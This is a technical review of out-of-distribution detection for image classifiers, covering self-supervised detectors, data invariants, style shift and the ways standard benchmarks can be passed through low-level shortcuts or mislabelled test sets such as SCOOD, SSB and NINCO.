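To test for label blindness, Yang, Yu and Desell take the familiar and new images from the same collection. They pick a quarter of the classes at random as OOD, train on the rest, and repeat this with three random splits. Their three main collections contain classes that look alike: faces with seven expressions, 196 models of car, and 101 kinds of food. They argue that such cases are unavoidable in practice. For example, a medical dataset collected today can't include diseases that appear later.

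They tested SimCLR and rotation prediction, each with a nearest-neighbour distance and a Mahalanobis distance to the centre of all the training images. They also tested a diffusion model that fills in hidden parts of an image, scoring each image by how much the result differs from the original. For comparison, they included MSP from a classifier trained with labels, and CLIPN, which uses class names.

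| AUROC for held-out classes | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained with labels, MSP | 71% | 69% | 79% |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbour | 52% | 53% | 61% |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis | 55% | 53% | 64% |
| Rotation, nearest neighbour | 46% | 51% | 50% |
| Rotation, Mahalanobis | 47% | 51% | 51% |
| Diffusion, perceptual difference | 55% | 54% | 53% |
| Diffusion, pixel difference | 55% | 52% | 53% |
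| CLIPN, MSP | 59% | 77% | 81% |
| CLIPN, "agree to differ" score | 44% | 81% | 85% |

On faces and cars, all the methods trained only on unlabelled images performed close to chance. SimCLR with nearest-neighbour distances reached 99.7% when faces were familiar and CIFAR-10 photographs were new, so the same kind of detector can be almost perfect at rejecting photographs of other things and close to chance at detecting a new expression. Labels helped, but not enough for reliable detection. At the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, MSP, which uses a classifier trained with labels, still missed 81% to 89% of images from the held-out classes.

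An AUROC near 50% doesn't prove that the features contain no information about the labels. Training an oracle like those of Li and colleagues on all seven expressions could show whether the features contain any.

### When the theorem's assumptions hold

The features a network learns without labels could plausibly be independent of facial expression. The same person can smile or frown with the same hair and lighting, so a network can match two copies of a photograph without using the mouth. Yang, Yu and Desell visualised an example in which SimCLR's features depended little on the mouth and eyebrows.

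Independence is much less plausible for CIFAR-10, where airplanes and dogs differ in shape, colour and usual surroundings. A network that learns to match these images will almost certainly learn something related to their classes. In the Adjacent OOD test on CIFAR-10, SimCLR scored 78% and MSP scored 85%.

A network's ability to rely on the background also depends on which images it has to tell apart. If two photographs share a background, the network may need the animal to distinguish them. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2020) tested how simple cues compete with objects by adding handwritten digits to ImageNet photographs. As the number of different digits in the training set rose, SimCLR-style features became better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising objects, while the accuracy of a network trained with object labels barely changed. *Can contrastive learning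 avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) found that changing which images a network must match or distinguish changes the features it learns. The designer of the surrogate task can therefore supply some of the missing information without labelling any images.

The bottleneck assumption is less secure. SimCLR's training loss has no term that penalises extra information, so any compression must arise indirectly. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) reviews experiments with conflicting results on whether networks discard information during training, partly because the results depend heavily on how researchers estimate that information. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) avoided this problem by calculating the information exactly in networks with rounded values, and found that networks with many neurons in each layer lost none. The strict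 theorem therefore describes an idealised network, and the Adjacent OOD results are better evidence about real ones.

Yang, Yu and Desell also conclude that no unlabelled method can work for every possible set of labels, because any compression loses information that some label could depend on. This is correct but very general. Nobody may need the labels that depend on the lost information, and training with labels also loses information.

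A later paper, *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025), applies the same reasoning to classifiers. If all the training images are X-rays, a classifier doesn't need to record that they are X-rays. The paper compares a classifier fine-tuned on each of ten specialised collections with a small version of DINOv2, which was trained on varied unlabelled images. DINOv2 with a nearest-neighbour distance had an average AUROC of 99.6% for images from other domains and 65% for held-out classes. MSP from the classifier reached 87% for other domains and 78% for held-out classes. Using DINOv2 to reject other domains, and then a nearest-neighbour distance on the classifier's features, gave 99% and 76% respectively. Labels therefore helped most with new classes that looked like the old ones. *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Sun and Li, 2024)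 reports the same pattern on CIFAR-100, where labels improved AUROC by 12.3% for similar new images and 6.1% for dissimilar ones.

### Class names as a substitute for labelled images

CLIP, a vision-language model, learns from captioned images to give each image and its caption similar features. A user can write the known classes as phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and measure how closely a new image matches any of them. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes detectors that also include phrases for everything else, such as "an unrelated object". The user doesn't have to label any images, but still specifies which differences matter by choosing the phrases.

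In the Adjacent OOD test, CLIPN, a detector based on CLIP, beat the labelled classifier on cars and food with the two scores in the table, but it did badly on faces. Yang, Yu and Desell attribute the difference to the captions used in pre-training. Many captions name the make and model of a car or the dish in a photograph, but captions containing "angry" often belong to pictures without a human face, such as an angry fist. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on examples, not on an experiment that changed the captions. The good results on cars and food are also weak evidence of how CLIPN would handle classes absent from pre-training, because the captions may have included the held-out classes.

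Class names can supply the missing information about which changes matter only if pre-training has connected them with the right visual differences. *COOkeD* (2025) reports that CLIP was very poor at detecting new textures similar to the known ones, and that a ResNet-18 trained on texture images did much better.

Lee, Cao and colleagues found that these detectors tolerate common image noise but are highly sensitive to how the prompts are phrased. *NegRefine* (2025) describes a problem with detectors that compare the names of known classes with a long list of outside words. CLIP tends to score specific words higher than general ones, so if "dog" is a known class and "poodle" is on the outside list, the detector may flag a poodle as unfamiliar even though it belongs to a known class.

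### Detecting changes in what was constant

*Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, 2021) proposes a definition of OOD that needs no labels. An image is OOD if it breaks an invariant, a property that stayed constant across the training set. If every training image shows a white pentagon at the same angle, a rotated pentagon is OOD. If the training images instead show many white shapes at the same angle, a new white shape at that angle is not OOD, because shape varied in the training set.

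Formally, an invariant is a function g of an image's features f that equals zero for every training image but not for every possible image. Real data satisfy this only approximately, so the method looks for functions gₖ that stay close to zero, and scores a new image by

s² = Σₖ gₖ(f)² / eₖ

where eₖ is the average of gₖ² over the training set. Suppose one property has a standard deviation of 10 in the training images and another 0.1. A change of one unit adds only 0.01 to the score for the first property but 100 for the second. If the functions are linear, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the average training image in feature space.

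This gives a reason to expect the Mahalanobis distance to work without class labels. Across 73 experiments in five groups, it averaged an AUROC of 86.5% with features from an ImageNet-trained network, compared with 84.1% for the next best method. Detection depended mostly on feature directions that varied little. When Doorenbos and colleagues added directions from the least variable upwards, performance levelled off once those directions accounted for as little as 3% of the variance. When they started from the most variable, the directions had to account for more than 80% before performance levelled off.

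They then increased the number of CIFAR-10 classes in the training set while keeping its size constant. The Mahalanobis detector became worse at flagging a held-out class but still flagged SVHN and MNIST digits. Doorenbos and colleagues consider this correct, because class is no longer an invariant when the training images show several classes. They left CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 out of their benchmark for the same reason.

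By this definition, a detector trained on four kinds of animal need not flag a fox. The definition makes the detector's behaviour consistent, but it doesn't help a user who needs foxes flagged. An invariant can also be irrelevant to the task. For example, if all the training scans come from one machine, a healthy scan from another may break an invariant.

*Learning Non-Linear Invariants for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, 2024) replaces the linear functions with a neural network. Combined with a nearest-neighbour score, this change raised the average only from 86.5% to 87.9% on images, but from 82.9% to 93.5% on six tabular datasets. The linear method already performed well on images, perhaps because the pre-trained network had made many invariants roughly linear. That network was trained on ImageNet's labels, so the image detectors indirectly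 used some label information.

### Novelty detection under style shift

Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025), in *A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection Under Style Shifts*, try to make a detector ignore style without labels for classes or styles. They create new styles, which the detector should accept, by altering images lightly, for example by changing the colours. To create new content, they use a pre-trained network to find the regions that most affect its output, then strongly distort a region covering 20% to 50% of the image.

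The detector consists of a pre-trained "teacher" network and a "student" network trained from scratch. The student learns to match the teacher's output on familiar images and to differ from it on distorted ones. The difference between their outputs is the OOD score.

Mirzaei and colleagues tested a new method on 12 pairs of datasets. The two datasets in each pair had the same familiar and new content but different styles. The new method's average AUROC was 88% in the training style and 77% in the other style. Among ten existing methods, the best averages were 83% and 64%. On brain scans, where the detector had to flag tumours, one existing method fell from 99% to 44% when the style changed, while the new method fell from 98% to 79%. The training scans showed the skull and the scans in the other style didn't, so a detector could have learned to treat the skull as a sign of a familiar image.

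Detection in the new style got worse when Mirzaei and colleagues distorted random regions instead of chosen ones. The AUROC fell from 88% to 78% on photographs of manufactured products and from 74% to 65% on Waterbirds. The pre-trained network and the list of light alterations therefore provide information about what counts as content, but not always enough, since an existing method reached 79% on Waterbirds in the new style.

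The AUROC in the new style compares familiar and new content only within that style, so it doesn't show whether a threshold set in the old style would flag familiar images in the new one.

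## How could detectors pass standard benchmarks without using content?

In the usual benchmark for OOD detection, all the familiar images come from one dataset and all the unfamiliar ones from another. Researchers train a model on CIFAR-10, for example, mix its 10,000 test images with images from SVHN, LSUN or TinyImageNet, and measure how well a detector separates the two sources. This is easy to set up, because every image from the other dataset counts as OOD. But a detector can raise its score by using any difference between the datasets, including differences in how the datasets were made.

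Differences unrelated to content are hard to avoid, because datasets come from different cameras and websites and use different compression. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so researchers have to shrink the much larger photographs in LSUN and ImageNet or cut small patches from them. A patch from a photograph of a bedroom may show nothing but wall, and a shrunken photograph carries traces of the software that shrank it. A detector can use either clue to tell these images from CIFAR-10 without recognising a bedroom.

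The datasets can also overlap in content. Ahmed and Courville point out that TinyImageNet contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are all CIFAR-10 classes. A detector that uses content should accept many of these images, so a nearly perfect result on this pair suggests that the detector recognises the dataset instead.

### Detection from single pixels

To find out how little information a detector needs to pass the benchmarks, Ahmed and Courville fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to the pixel values of CIFAR-10, one colour channel at a time. The model describes which pixel values are common, but not how neighbouring pixels form edges or objects. They then used the likelihood it assigns to an image as the detection score.

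| Unfamiliar images | Average precision | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 96.8% | about 50% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 99.0% | about 50% |
| LSUN, resized | 99.8% | about 50% |
| iSUN (another collection of scenes) | 99.2% | about 50% |
| LSUN, cropped | 58.1% | about 50% |
| A CIFAR-10 class left out of training (average of ten) | 11.2% | 10% |

The chance levels differ because average precision depends on how common the unfamiliar images are. If a detector ranks images at random, the share of OOD images among those it has flagged stays, on average, equal to their share in the whole test. With 10,000 familiar and 10,000 unfamiliar images, that share is 50%. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images of each class, so with one class left out it is:

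1,000 / (1,000 + 9,000) = 10%

The fall from 99% to 11% therefore overstates the change, so it is fairer to compare each result with its chance level. The pixel model was nearly perfect on four standard datasets but only about one percentage point above chance on new objects from the same source. MSP from a trained classifier averaged 35% on the same task, so the held-out classes can be detected to some extent.

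A detector can separate most LSUN crops from CIFAR-10 images without understanding scenes, despite the weak result on this pair. Most of the crops are patches of nearly uniform colour and texture, so their pixels vary less than those in CIFAR-10 images, and the crops tend to get a high likelihood, as SVHN images do. When Ahmed and Courville instead flagged images with weak edges, average precision rose to about 87.5%. They chose this measure after looking at the crops, so it can't be compared fairly with a general detector, but it shows that measuring edges is nearly enough for this test.

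### Noise from faulty resizing

The widely used resized versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet are also faulty. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) found that incorrect resizing had added artificial noise to them. One common error that produces such noise is shrinking a photograph by keeping scattered pixels instead of averaging all of them. Suppose a photograph 256 pixels wide has random grain with a standard deviation of 40 brightness levels. Averaging each 8×8 block reduces the grain to 40/8 = 5 levels, but keeping one pixel per block leaves it at 40. The expected squared difference between neighbouring pixels due to grain is then 3,200 instead of 50.

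Tack and colleagues built a detector that measures only this kind of roughness. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, a quantity called total variation (TV), and compares the sum with the average for the training images:

smoothness score = | TV(x) − average TV of the training images |

They also made corrected versions of both datasets with a standard resizing function. The table shows the AUROC of the smoothness score and of several trained detectors, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. Their own detector, CSI, learns from unlabelled images by telling each image apart from other images and from rotated copies of itself.

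| Detector | LSUN, original | LSUN, corrected | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness score | 95.7% | 44.1% | 90.5% | 52.8% |
| Rotation prediction, no labels | 89.2% | 77.7% | 90.5% | 83.2% |
| CSI, no labels | 97.5% | 90.3% | 97.6% | 93.3% |
| Classifier trained with labels, MSP | 90.7% | 87.5% | 88.3% | 87.4% |

The smoothness score beat both rotation prediction and MSP on the original LSUN files but was no better than guessing on the corrected ones. Its AUROC was 86% on SVHN and 52% on CIFAR-100, so smoothness separates CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers but not from the small object photographs in CIFAR-100.

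A detector that could have used the noise didn't necessarily use it. MSP lost only 1 to 3 points after the correction, so most of its success on these datasets must come from something else. Rotation prediction lost 7 to 12 points, which suggests that the noise helped it more. The comparison isolates the effect of resizing better for LSUN, where both versions cover the same ten kinds of scene. For ImageNet, Tack and colleagues drew the corrected images from a different selection of classes and removed four that overlapped with CIFAR-10, so the content changed along with the resizing.

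Faulty resizing also can't explain all of the pixel model's success, because the model reached 96.8% on TinyImageNet images that were cropped instead of shrunk.

### A linear test for house numbers

The CIFAR-10 and SVHN pair has no known resizing fault, and it became the standard example of likelihood failing as a detector. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, the 2020 paper on typical sets, Wang and colleagues tested whether this pair requires a neural network. They fitted a single multivariate Gaussian to the raw pixels. This model represents only the average image and how pairs of pixel values vary together.

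The Gaussian reproduced the failure, with an AUROC of 2% for SVHN. The two deep generative models tested, PixelCNN++ and the related PixelSNAIL, fell below 50% on the same four dataset pairs as the Gaussian.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood, deep model | Likelihood, Gaussian | Linear white-noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 88% | 77% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 16% | 2% | 95% |
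| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 82% | 72% | 90% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 15% | 3% | 99% |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 28% | 11% | 92% |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 5% | 0% | 99% |

The last column comes from the same Gaussian, used differently. The white-noise test treats an image as a sequence of 3,072 colour values and predicts each value from the earlier ones with a linear formula fitted to the training images. It then computes the scaled prediction errors:

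Tₜ = (xₜ − predicted xₜ) / (usual size of the error at position t)

For familiar images, the formula should use up all the linear structure, leaving errors that are uncorrelated with each other. Statisticians call such a sequence white noise. If an image comes from a source with different structure, the formula predicts it less well in a systematic way, and neighbouring errors tend to resemble each other. The test measures this with the Box–Pierce statistic, a standard tool for analysing time series:

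Q = d Σₗ rₗ²

Here d is the number of colour values and rₗ is the correlation between errors that are l places apart. A larger Q means a more unusual image. Wang and colleagues compared only errors directly above one another in the image. One row holds 32 × 3 = 96 values, and they used distances up to 1,200, so the sum has 12 terms.

Because d is large, Q can detect weak correlations. If the errors are independent, each of Q's 12 terms averages about 1, so Q averages about 12, with a standard deviation of about 5. A correlation of only 0.1 at one distance adds 3,072 × 0.1² ≈ 31, or about six standard deviations, which raises Q to about 43.

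This procedure reached an AUROC of 95% on SVHN without identifying digits or animals, so a detector can pass the best-known test in the field by checking how each pixel depends on earlier ones. Replacing the linear predictions with those of PixelCNN++ lowered the AUROC on SVHN to 83% but raised it on CelebA from 67% to 97%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the failure of likelihood on these pairs is weak evidence that deep models are badly calibrated, since a different test built on the same model can succeed. They also conclude that a model can't be assumed to have learned about content because it succeeds on the pairs, which is weak evidence of such learning. The second conclusion is more secure because it requires only one example of a detector that succeeds without knowledge of content.

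### Redesigned benchmarks

Wang and colleagues then built benchmarks that reduce the low-level differences. In the first, CIFAR-10 was again the familiar dataset. The unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, with all vehicles and all animals other than insects removed, which left groups such as flowers, furniture and insects. These images differ more in content from CIFAR-10 than the full CIFAR-100 does. Both datasets come from 80 Million Tiny Images, so differences in collection and processing should be small.

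They tried several tests with each model. The two-sided test flags likelihoods that are unusually high or low, and the complexity correction comes from Serrà and colleagues. For VAEs, they applied the white-noise test to the part of the image that the model failed to reconstruct.

| Model | Likelihood | Two-sided likelihood | Complexity correction | White-noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 49% | 57% | 61% | 58% |
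| Gaussian on pixels | 56% | 59% | not tested | 60% |
| VAE with a code of 64 numbers | 51% | 55% | 64% | 84% |
| VAE with a code of 512 numbers | 59% | 58% | 73% | 80% |

The linear white-noise test fell from 95% on SVHN to 60% on the CIFAR-100 subset, although flowers and furniture are plainly different from animals and vehicles. In a separate comparison with a smaller PixelCNN++, two other methods that had looked successful also fell between the same datasets. The complexity correction dropped from 80% to 63%, and the background-model ratio of Ren and colleagues dropped from 79% to 45%.

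The VAE results are more encouraging. Wang and colleagues take them as evidence that VAEs can distinguish content, which is plausible because the VAE was trained to reconstruct animals and vehicles and may reconstruct flowers less accurately. But flowers also differ from animals in colour and texture, so the VAE could be detecting these low-level differences even though the images come from the same source.

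The second redesign used BigGAN, a network that generates images of a requested ImageNet class. Wang and colleagues made the familiar data by requesting two classes at once, with equal weight, which produced blended images. The unfamiliar data were ordinary generated images of either class. The team chose three pairs of classes with similar backgrounds: sea snake and electric ray, bus and vending machine, and elephant and magpie.

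No test did best on all three pairs. Ordinary likelihood, which had failed badly on house numbers, scored at least 57% on every pair. The complexity correction reached 93% for elephants and magpies with the smaller VAE, but only 48% for buses and vending machines with PixelCNN++. In that case the unfamiliar images were slightly more complex than the familiar ones, the reverse of what the correction assumes.

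Even these images contained low-level clues. The linear white-noise test had an AUROC of 76% for buses and vending machines, presumably because blending two classes also changes the texture. Generating both groups with the same network doesn't ensure that they differ only in content.

A benchmark can also mislead when researchers use it to judge the generative model. Earlier work had found that energy-based models, which learn an unnormalised density, gave SVHN a lower likelihood than CIFAR-10, and this looked like a sign of a better model. To check this on data with a known density, Wang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ and an energy-based model on 80,000 images generated by a VAE. They made unfamiliar images by setting half of the VAE's code to zero, which raises their true density. The energy-based model gave these images a higher density on average, but its densities for familiar and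 unfamiliar images overlapped much more than the true densities. A model can therefore give unfamiliar images too low a likelihood, and this error would count as a success on a benchmark.

### Rankings that change with the datasets

If different datasets offer different clues, the best detector should depend on which datasets a researcher picks. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, tested this on 16 pairs built from three familiar and seven unfamiliar datasets, using the same network design and training procedure throughout. Besides MSP and the Mahalanobis score, they tested ODIN, which divides the logits by a constant before the softmax to make the probabilities less extreme. The full version of ODIN also alters the input slightly, but they switched this off when they had no OOD images for choosing the size of the alteration.

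| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.7% | 85.6% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 95.0% | 95.7% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.1% | 78.5% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 80.7% | 81.2% | 88.1% |

None of the three detectors beat another on all 16 pairs. Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 12, but on only 3 when Tajwar and colleagues trained the networks on a tenth of the data. They attribute the drop to Mahalanobis's covariance matrix, which takes many examples to estimate well.

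Two small examples show why neither confidence scores nor distance scores always work best. In the first, two familiar classes cluster around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the unfamiliar points lie around (6.5, 6.5). A linear classifier puts its boundary between the familiar clusters and becomes more confident further from it, so it is most confident about the unfamiliar points. Maximum softmax probability (MSP), which measures this confidence, has an AUROC of 0%, while the distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 100%. In the second example, the unfamiliar points lie near the boundary, next to a few stray training points. MSP then has an AUROC of 100%, and the distance score has 32.5%.

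Some of the measured differences may come from the resizing fault, because Tajwar and colleagues used the original resized files of LSUN and TinyImageNet. These files account for 6 of the 16 pairs. Mahalanobis beat ODIN on all 6, but on only 6 of the other 10. This doesn't prove that the resizing fault caused the wins, but a researcher who tested mainly on those files would have had good reason to think Mahalanobis was the better method.

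Tuning detectors on images from the unfamiliar dataset also changes their ranking. When Tajwar and colleagues did this for CIFAR-100 against SVHN, ODIN's AUROC rose from 81% to 96% and Mahalanobis's rose from 88% to 94%, so ODIN overtook Mahalanobis. Ahmed and Courville object to this practice because engineers usually won't have examples of the anomalies in advance.

Tajwar and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is too broad for one general ranking and recommend more specific tasks. Ahmed and Courville similarly argue for tests that leave out one class of a single dataset. Wang and colleagues add that low-level benchmarks are still useful, since a difference between hospitals' X-ray machines can mislead a diagnostic model and may be worth detecting.

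### Familiar classes labelled as unfamiliar

The faults described so far make detectors look better than they are. Balachandran studied one that makes them look worse, in which a class labelled OOD is still in the detector's reference data. The detector correctly treated office memos as familiar, but the benchmark counted this as an error, which caused the AUROC of 33%. Removing the memos and retraining the model raised it to 91%.

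Balachandran proposes a check for such leaks that requires no retraining. A network usually separates a class it was trained on from the others almost perfectly, so an oracle trained with labels should do very well. A detector without labels should do badly, because the class is part of the data it treats as normal. The check raises an alarm if the oracle's AUROC is at least 95% and the better of two ordinary detectors, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour, is below 65%.

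To validate the check, Balachandran deliberately leaked classes in 20 tests and prepared 32 clean ones, using four networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The check caught 18 of the leaks and raised one false alarm. The most informative comparison used the same network and OOD class, with and without that class in the reference data. The better detector's AUROC was between 25% and 78% with the class included, and between 81% and 100% without it. Because the tests share four networks, they are not fully independent.

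Balachandran then applied the check to 24 common combinations of network and unfamiliar dataset. It flagged only one, a network trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. This was a false alarm, because CIFAR-10 was not in the reference data. CIFAR-10's broad categories resemble many of CIFAR-100's narrower ones, so the pair is hard even without a leak. A low AUROC and a successful oracle therefore suggest a leak but don't prove it. Removing the suspected class from the reference data and measuring again gives stronger evidence.

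The audit found no leaks of this kind in the usual benchmarks, where the unfamiliar images come from a separate dataset. Such leaks can occur when researchers pick an OOD class from the training dataset and forget to remove it from the training data. Separate datasets have a different contamination problem. Balachandran, citing earlier work by Bitterwolf and colleagues, reports that more than half of the images in some popular OOD test sets for ImageNet show objects from ImageNet's own classes. A detector that correctly accepts these images scores worse than one that rejects them for coming from another source.

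## What should a fair test set change, and what should it hold fixed?

To test whether a detector responds to content, a test set should change what the images show and keep everything else the same, including the camera, file processing and style. It also needs correct labels. No existing design meets all of these requirements.

| Design | What changes | What the design controls | What can still give the answer away |
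|---|---|---|---|
| Leave one class out of a dataset | The class | Collection and processing | The usual background of the class |
| Choose new classes by similarity to known ones | The class, in graded steps | How different the new classes are | Colour and other visible traits |
| Relabel test images by content | The class and the source | Whether labels match content | The source |
| Add known classes in new styles | The class and the style | Whether a new style alone counts as OOD | Style, if new classes keep the old one |
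| Generate images | How much classifiers disagree | Overall look | Oddly arranged image parts |

### Leaving out one class at a time

Ahmed and Courville recommend training a classifier on all but one class of a dataset, measuring how well its scores pick out the missing class, and repeating this for every class. All the images come from the same dataset, so a detector can't succeed by recognising the source. With MSP on CIFAR-10, average precision ranged from 14% for automobiles to 49% for deer, where chance is 10%. Automobiles may be hard to detect because trucks remain among the training classes. The Adjacent OOD test works in a similar way for detectors trained without labels.

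A class can still have its own typical surroundings. Ahmed and Courville point out that ringneck snakes are so small that most photographs show them in someone's hand, and that race cars usually appear on race tracks. A detector could flag the hand or the track instead of the snake or the car. Repeating the test with different classes makes it less likely that one such cue determines the result, but a detector that responds to backgrounds could still do well in every trial if each class has its own background.

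For a harder version, Ahmed and Courville chose five groups of similar ImageNet classes and left out one member at a time.

| Group | Classes | Average precision, chance | Average precision, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hounds | 12 | 8% | 24% |
| Cars | 10 | 10% | 22% |
| Colubrid snakes | 9 | 11% | 19% |
| Spiders | 6 | 17% | 21% |
| Fungi | 6 | 17% | 43% |

For one spider, *Argiope aurantia*, average precision was 13%, below chance. The classifier therefore tended to be more confident about this new spider than about the spiders it had learned.

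The design also showed that a change in training can improve accuracy without improving detection. Hiding a random patch near the centre of each CIFAR-10 training image raised accuracy from 96.0% to 96.3%, but average precision stayed at about 35%. Training the network to also predict how far an image had been rotated raised accuracy to 96.8% and average precision to 40%.

### Choosing new classes by similarity

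Leaving out classes at random gives little control over how different the new ones are from the known ones. Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) to control this. For its largest part, they used ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the known ones and took candidates for the new ones from the roughly 10,000 other categories in a larger version of ImageNet. All these categories appear in WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree, with "elephant" under "mammal" and "mammal" under "animal". For each candidate, they added up the number of steps along the tree to every known class. The 1,000 candidates with the largest totals form the Easy set, and the 1,000 with the smallest form the Hard set.

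The other parts use birds, cars and aircraft. Each collection covers one broad kind of thing, so it is clear what a new class is, such as a new species of bird. People had already labelled each bird photograph for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Vaze and colleagues recorded how often each attribute appears in each species, chose 100 species as known, and sorted the other 100 into Easy, Medium and Hard by how closely their attributes match those of a known species. Because ImageNet, the usual pre-training set, contains some of the same classes, they pre-trained their networks on unlabelled photographs of places instead.

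The difficulty of a test depends much more on which new classes it contains than on how many. With the maximum logit as the score, AUROC was 88% for the Easy birds and 79% for the Medium and Hard birds together, and for aircraft it was 91% and 82%. On ImageNet, moving from the Easy to the Hard set lowered AUROC by 5 to 6 points, while testing on 10,000 randomly chosen new classes instead of 1,000 lowered it by only about 0.6.

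Many of the attributes are colours and shapes, so an Easy bird differs from the known birds in plumage as well as species. The gap between Easy and Hard therefore doesn't show that the detector recognises species. The Hard set is the better test of content because its new species share more of these traits with known ones.

### Relabelling images by content

For their SCOOD benchmark, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, kept the usual mixture of datasets but corrected its labels. They first found the classes in each unfamiliar dataset that match a CIFAR-10 class, such as Chihuahuas and golden retrievers, and counted every image in those classes as ID. They then searched the remaining classes by hand for images that also show a known object. The relabeling moved 1,207 of TinyImageNet's 10,000 test images to ID.

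Detectors that had seemed almost perfect then did much worse. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, ODIN missed 0.5% of the unfamiliar images under the old labels and 55% under the new ones. For the energy score, the figure rose from 2% to 51%. Yang and colleagues conclude that existing detectors respond to small differences between the sources and ignore content.

We can check this by calculating how a detector would score if it recognised only which dataset an image came from. The ID set now has 11,207 images, and the threshold must accept 95% of them, or 10,647. CIFAR-10 supplies 10,000 of these, so the other 647 must come from the 1,207 relabelled images, which is 54% of them. This detector can't tell the relabelled images from the rest of TinyImageNet, so it would also accept 54% of the new objects. ODIN's 55% is close to this, which supports the conclusion of Yang and colleagues.

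The same calculation reveals a weakness in the benchmark. The detector would rank the CIFAR-10 images perfectly and the relabelled ones at chance:

AUROC = (10,000 × 100% + 1,207 × 50%) / 11,207 = 94.6%

A detector that uses no information about content would therefore score higher than ODIN, whose AUROC was 88.8%. Relabelling alone could not have lowered ODIN's score quite that far, because its AUROC would have been about 89% even if it had ranked every relabelled image as more unusual than every new object. The two tests probably also differ in something else, such as the image files.

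Testers could close the loophole by comparing the 1,207 relabelled images only with the new objects from TinyImageNet, because a detector that recognised only the source would then score 50%. Relabelling changes almost nothing in some other datasets. In LSUN, a collection of scenes, it moved only 2 of the 10,000 images to the ID side.

Researchers still use SCOOD, and now also use it to train detectors. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting in which the detector learns from labelled ID images and an unlabelled mixture of known and new classes. In the 2021 experiments, this mixture came from TinyImageNet's training set, so the detectors had already seen images from one of the test sources.

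### Known objects in tests for new ones

The same problem is worse for ImageNet, because its 1,000 classes cover much of what people photograph. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) treat an image as OOD only if it shows no object from any known class, even in the background. They looked through 400 random images from each common test set and left out unclear cases.

| Test set for ImageNet classifiers | Images that show a known class |
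|---|---|
| Places | 60% |
| Species | 57% |
| SSB, Easy | 53% |
| SSB, Hard | 42% |
| Textures | 26% |
| ImageNet-O | 20% |
| OpenImage-O | 5% |
| iNaturalist plants | 3% |

Sometimes a whole class that is meant to be out-of-distribution overlaps with a known class. The largest group in Species is fungi, for example, but ImageNet has a class called "mushroom". In other cases an individual image contains a known object, as when an image in the "striped" category of Textures shows a zebra.

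SSB's method of choosing classes may have included some of these. Suppose a candidate is an average of 12 steps from each of 1,000 known classes, for a total of 12,000. If the candidate is instead a subtype of one known class, one step away from it, the total falls by 11. Such a class could still end up in the Easy set.

These errors put better classifiers at a disadvantage. In one photograph of a flying fox, a vision transformer recognised the oranges in the background, which are a known class. Its confidence was high, so the test counted the photograph as a missed OOD image. A weaker ResNet-50 misclassified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so the test counted that as a success.

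The effect on SSB must be large. Suppose a detector rejects every image of a new class in the Easy set and gives the 53% that show known classes the same scores as ordinary ImageNet images. Its AUROC would be 47% × 100% + 53% × 50% ≈ 73%. The maximum logit reached 79% with a ResNet-50, so it must have scored many images of known objects as unusual, which raised its AUROC.

Removing the mislabelled images changed both the detectors' scores and the gap between them. For a vision transformer on Species, the share of OOD images missed fell by 26 points with MSP and by 33 points with the Mahalanobis score. On Places, it fell by 20 points with MSP and by 26 with Mahalanobis.

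Bitterwolf and colleagues then built a clean test set called NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects). They chose candidate classes, mostly from Species, and checked the definition of each against WordNet, species lists and Wikipedia. They inspected every image themselves, with a classifier's five best guesses beside it as a reminder of the 1,000 known classes. They removed any image that showed or might show a known object, and any that didn't show the new object itself, such as photographs of animal tracks. NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 classes.

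Scoring each NINCO class separately reveals failures that an average hides. The best detector, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score, missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which classifiers often confuse with sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which they confuse with bagels. The fur seals can be distinguished, since a similar network trained on 21,000 categories, including fur seals, labelled 92% of them correctly.

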